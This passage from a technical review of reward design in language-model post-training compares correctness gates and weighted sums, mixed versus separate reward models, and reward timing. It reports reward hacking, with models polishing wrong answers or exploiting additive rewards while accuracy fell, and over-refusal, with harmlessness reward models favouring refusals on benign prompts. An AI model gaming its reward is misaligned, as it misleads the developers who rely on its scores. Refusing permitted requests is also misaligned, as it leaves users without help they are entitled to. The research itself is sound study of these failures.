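where "correct" is either 1 or 0. Suppose a checker counts an answer as correct if at least 90% of its claims are true, and w is 0.5. The detailed election answer earns 0, and the shorter one earns 1.35. If the developer simply added the scores, as correct + 0.5 × helpfulness, the detailed answer would earn 0.45.

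The choice of rule matters most on questions where every attempt is wrong. Under the additive rule, a polished wrong answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 earns 0.45, while a clumsy one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.10. Training then teaches the model to polish its wrong answers. If only correct answers can earn the helpfulness bonus, both earn zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

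Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem with a search agent, a model that looks up information over several turns. Its reward had five parts, and the model learned to exploit the version that added them together. Verma responded by making the reward depend on correctness. In one of the book's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A developer watching only the reward would have mistaken this for progress.

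Verma reports that training on answer overlap alone collapsed, but training with several rewards did not. This suggests that the other scores are worth keeping, but that wrong answers should not receive them. Verma used one or a few graphics processors, so larger training runs may behave differently.

Correctness bonuses have drawbacks too. A model that never answers correctly gets no signal about how to improve. They also encourage guessing unless the developer subtracts points for mistakes. They suit questions with one checkable answer better than long explanations, where someone has to decide how many errors an answer can contain and still count as correct.

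### Can one reward model learn two criteria?

All four rules need separate scores. A developer could instead train a single reward model on a mix of comparisons for two criteria, and the model would learn how to balance them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, using Anthropic's 2022 data. They trained 54 reward models, one for each combination of six base models, three random seeds and three datasets (helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, or both). The table shows how often each reward model agreed with raters on new comparisons of the kind it had trained on.

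| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

The mixed models always did worse than the average of the two specialised models. In the SmolLM2 family, the gap shrank from 6 points to 1 as the models grew, but GPT-2 showed no such trend. Reward models for commercial systems are usually much larger than these, so the gap might be small for them.

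The specialised harmlessness models did well on dangerous prompts partly because they had mostly learned to favour refusals. They rated the refusal higher 98.7% of the time on those prompts, but on harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, they rated the useful answer higher only 5.8% of the time. The mixed models scored 86.1% and 63.9% on the same two tests, a much better balance for most users.

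To find out where the criteria interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points but raised accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5.

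The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one criterion never lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialised models tended to shift the mixed model in opposite directions. The pattern was very weak on helpfulness tests, so the evidence of a conflict comes mainly from the harmlessness tests.

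The experiment tested whether the reward models could pick the one accurate answer out of four, although accuracy wasn't one of its criteria. The helpfulness models averaged 27.7%, the harmlessness models 32.5% and the mixed models 27.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. With the largest base model, the mixed version did best, at 37.5%. Mixing the two criteria isn't the main reason these reward models miss errors, since the helpfulness and harmlessness models miss nearly as many.

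Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 because it expected a single one to struggle with both criteria. The benefit seems modest on Meta's own tests. The safety model picked the answer that raters preferred in 64.5% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model did so in 62.8%. But Meta had also trained the helpfulness model on some safety data, so these results don't isolate the effect of using separate models. With separate models, a developer can also change the rule for combining scores without retraining either model.

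### When to add a reward, and how much weight to give it

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied these choices in a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They used a weighted sum in which the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer and could earn up to 0.05 more for faithfulness, meaning that its reasoning made proper use of what it had found. A separate language model judged faithfulness.

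The researchers tried adding the faithfulness reward from the start. They also tried training on correct answers alone for one pass through the data, then phasing in that reward over another half pass. The table shows averages over seven question sets.

| Faithfulness reward | Correct answers | Faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| From the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| Phased in later | 44.7% | 69.7% |

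Zhou and colleagues conclude that the early reward limited the model's exploration and led it to hack the faithfulness score. The claim about limited exploration is plausible. Three runs with the later reward scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so its advantage in correct answers is probably not chance, although Zhou and colleagues give only one result for the early reward.

Reward hacking is harder to establish. The model with the early reward answered as many questions correctly as the model with no faithfulness reward, and its reasoning scored much higher for faithfulness. Training may have just balanced correctness and faithfulness differently. The same judge supplied the reward and graded the result, so the scores can't show whether the reasoning improved. Human checks of both models' reasoning would help determine that.

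Raising the faithfulness weight above 0.05 made performance worse. A bonus of 0.05 is small next to the full point for a correct answer, but when all of a model's attempts at a question are wrong, it is the only part of the reward that differs between them. This must have happened often, since the model got more than half the questions wrong.

The figure of 0.05 isn't a general limit. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy gave faithful citation half the weight of a correct answer, and their models still gave better answers than the supervised versions. The right weight depends on how much each score varies and how easily a model can raise it without doing what the developer wants.

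### The training algorithm also changes the balance

Different algorithms can favour different criteria even with the same data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-7B on a mixture of general instructions and safety examples using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and has no penalty for drifting from a starting model. A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

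The algorithms had similar factuality scores on the kinds of prompts used in training, but DPO and KTO scored highest on unfamiliar prompts. DPO and PPO were the safest, while ORPO's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar data. PPO best balanced conciseness with proactivity, which here means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request.

DPO's lead in factuality fits the earlier finding by Ivison and colleagues that DPO usually beat PPO on TruthfulQA. But for instructions, Janiak and colleagues defined factuality as accuracy and completeness together, so an answer could score higher by covering more. The judge agreed with human experts 98.4% of the time on safety, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness, so small differences in factuality and conciseness scores may reflect the judge more than the algorithms.

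### What accuracy costs, and how to measure it

Scoring accuracy doesn't have to make a model less helpful. Zhou and colleagues got more faithful reasoning along with slightly more correct answers, and Chen and colleagues improved both precision and overall preference when they also rewarded relevance. But when Amatya and colleagues reproduced FLAME, helpfulness fell. The loss of helpfulness seems to depend on whether the rest of the reward still favors relevance and detail, and on how often the model responds to an accuracy reward by abstaining.

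How much safety is lost is much less clear, because few studies have scored accuracy and harm in the same training run. Bhatt and colleagues report fewer harmful answers and fewer hallucinations without a loss on the original tasks. Still, accuracy and safety can conflict. A correct guide to making a bomb scores higher once accuracy has a weight, so a developer who adds accuracy to a sum may need to raise the weight on safety as well, or apply the sum only to answers that pass a safety check.

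A fair test of an accuracy score, or of a rule for combining it with other scores, needs the same prompts, answers and labels in every condition. Dai and colleagues found that raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall verdict. If one model trains on separate labels and another on overall verdicts, any difference between the models could come from better labels instead of the combining rule.

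The total reward also needs to vary by the same amount in every condition researchers compare, because adding a score can strengthen the reward relative to β. Even if three criteria are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their sum is about 22% larger than that of the sum of two. Meta rescaled Llama 2's combined score before applying the drift penalty, and researchers could do the same in each condition.

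Answers should be similar in length, or researchers should at least report true and false claims separately for answers of similar length. Training can change how much a model writes. Bhatt and colleagues had to average each answer's log-probability over its length because the unadjusted version favoured long answers regardless of quality.

Comparing accuracy can also mislead when models abstain at different rates. Suppose a model trained with a strict accuracy gate answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, while a model trained with a weighted sum answers 90 and gets 60 right. The first looks more accurate, at 80% against 67%. But if 42 of the second model's 50 most confident answers are correct, the second model is more accurate when both answer 50 questions. The gate would then have taught the first model to abstain more without making it better at telling which of its answers are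 right.
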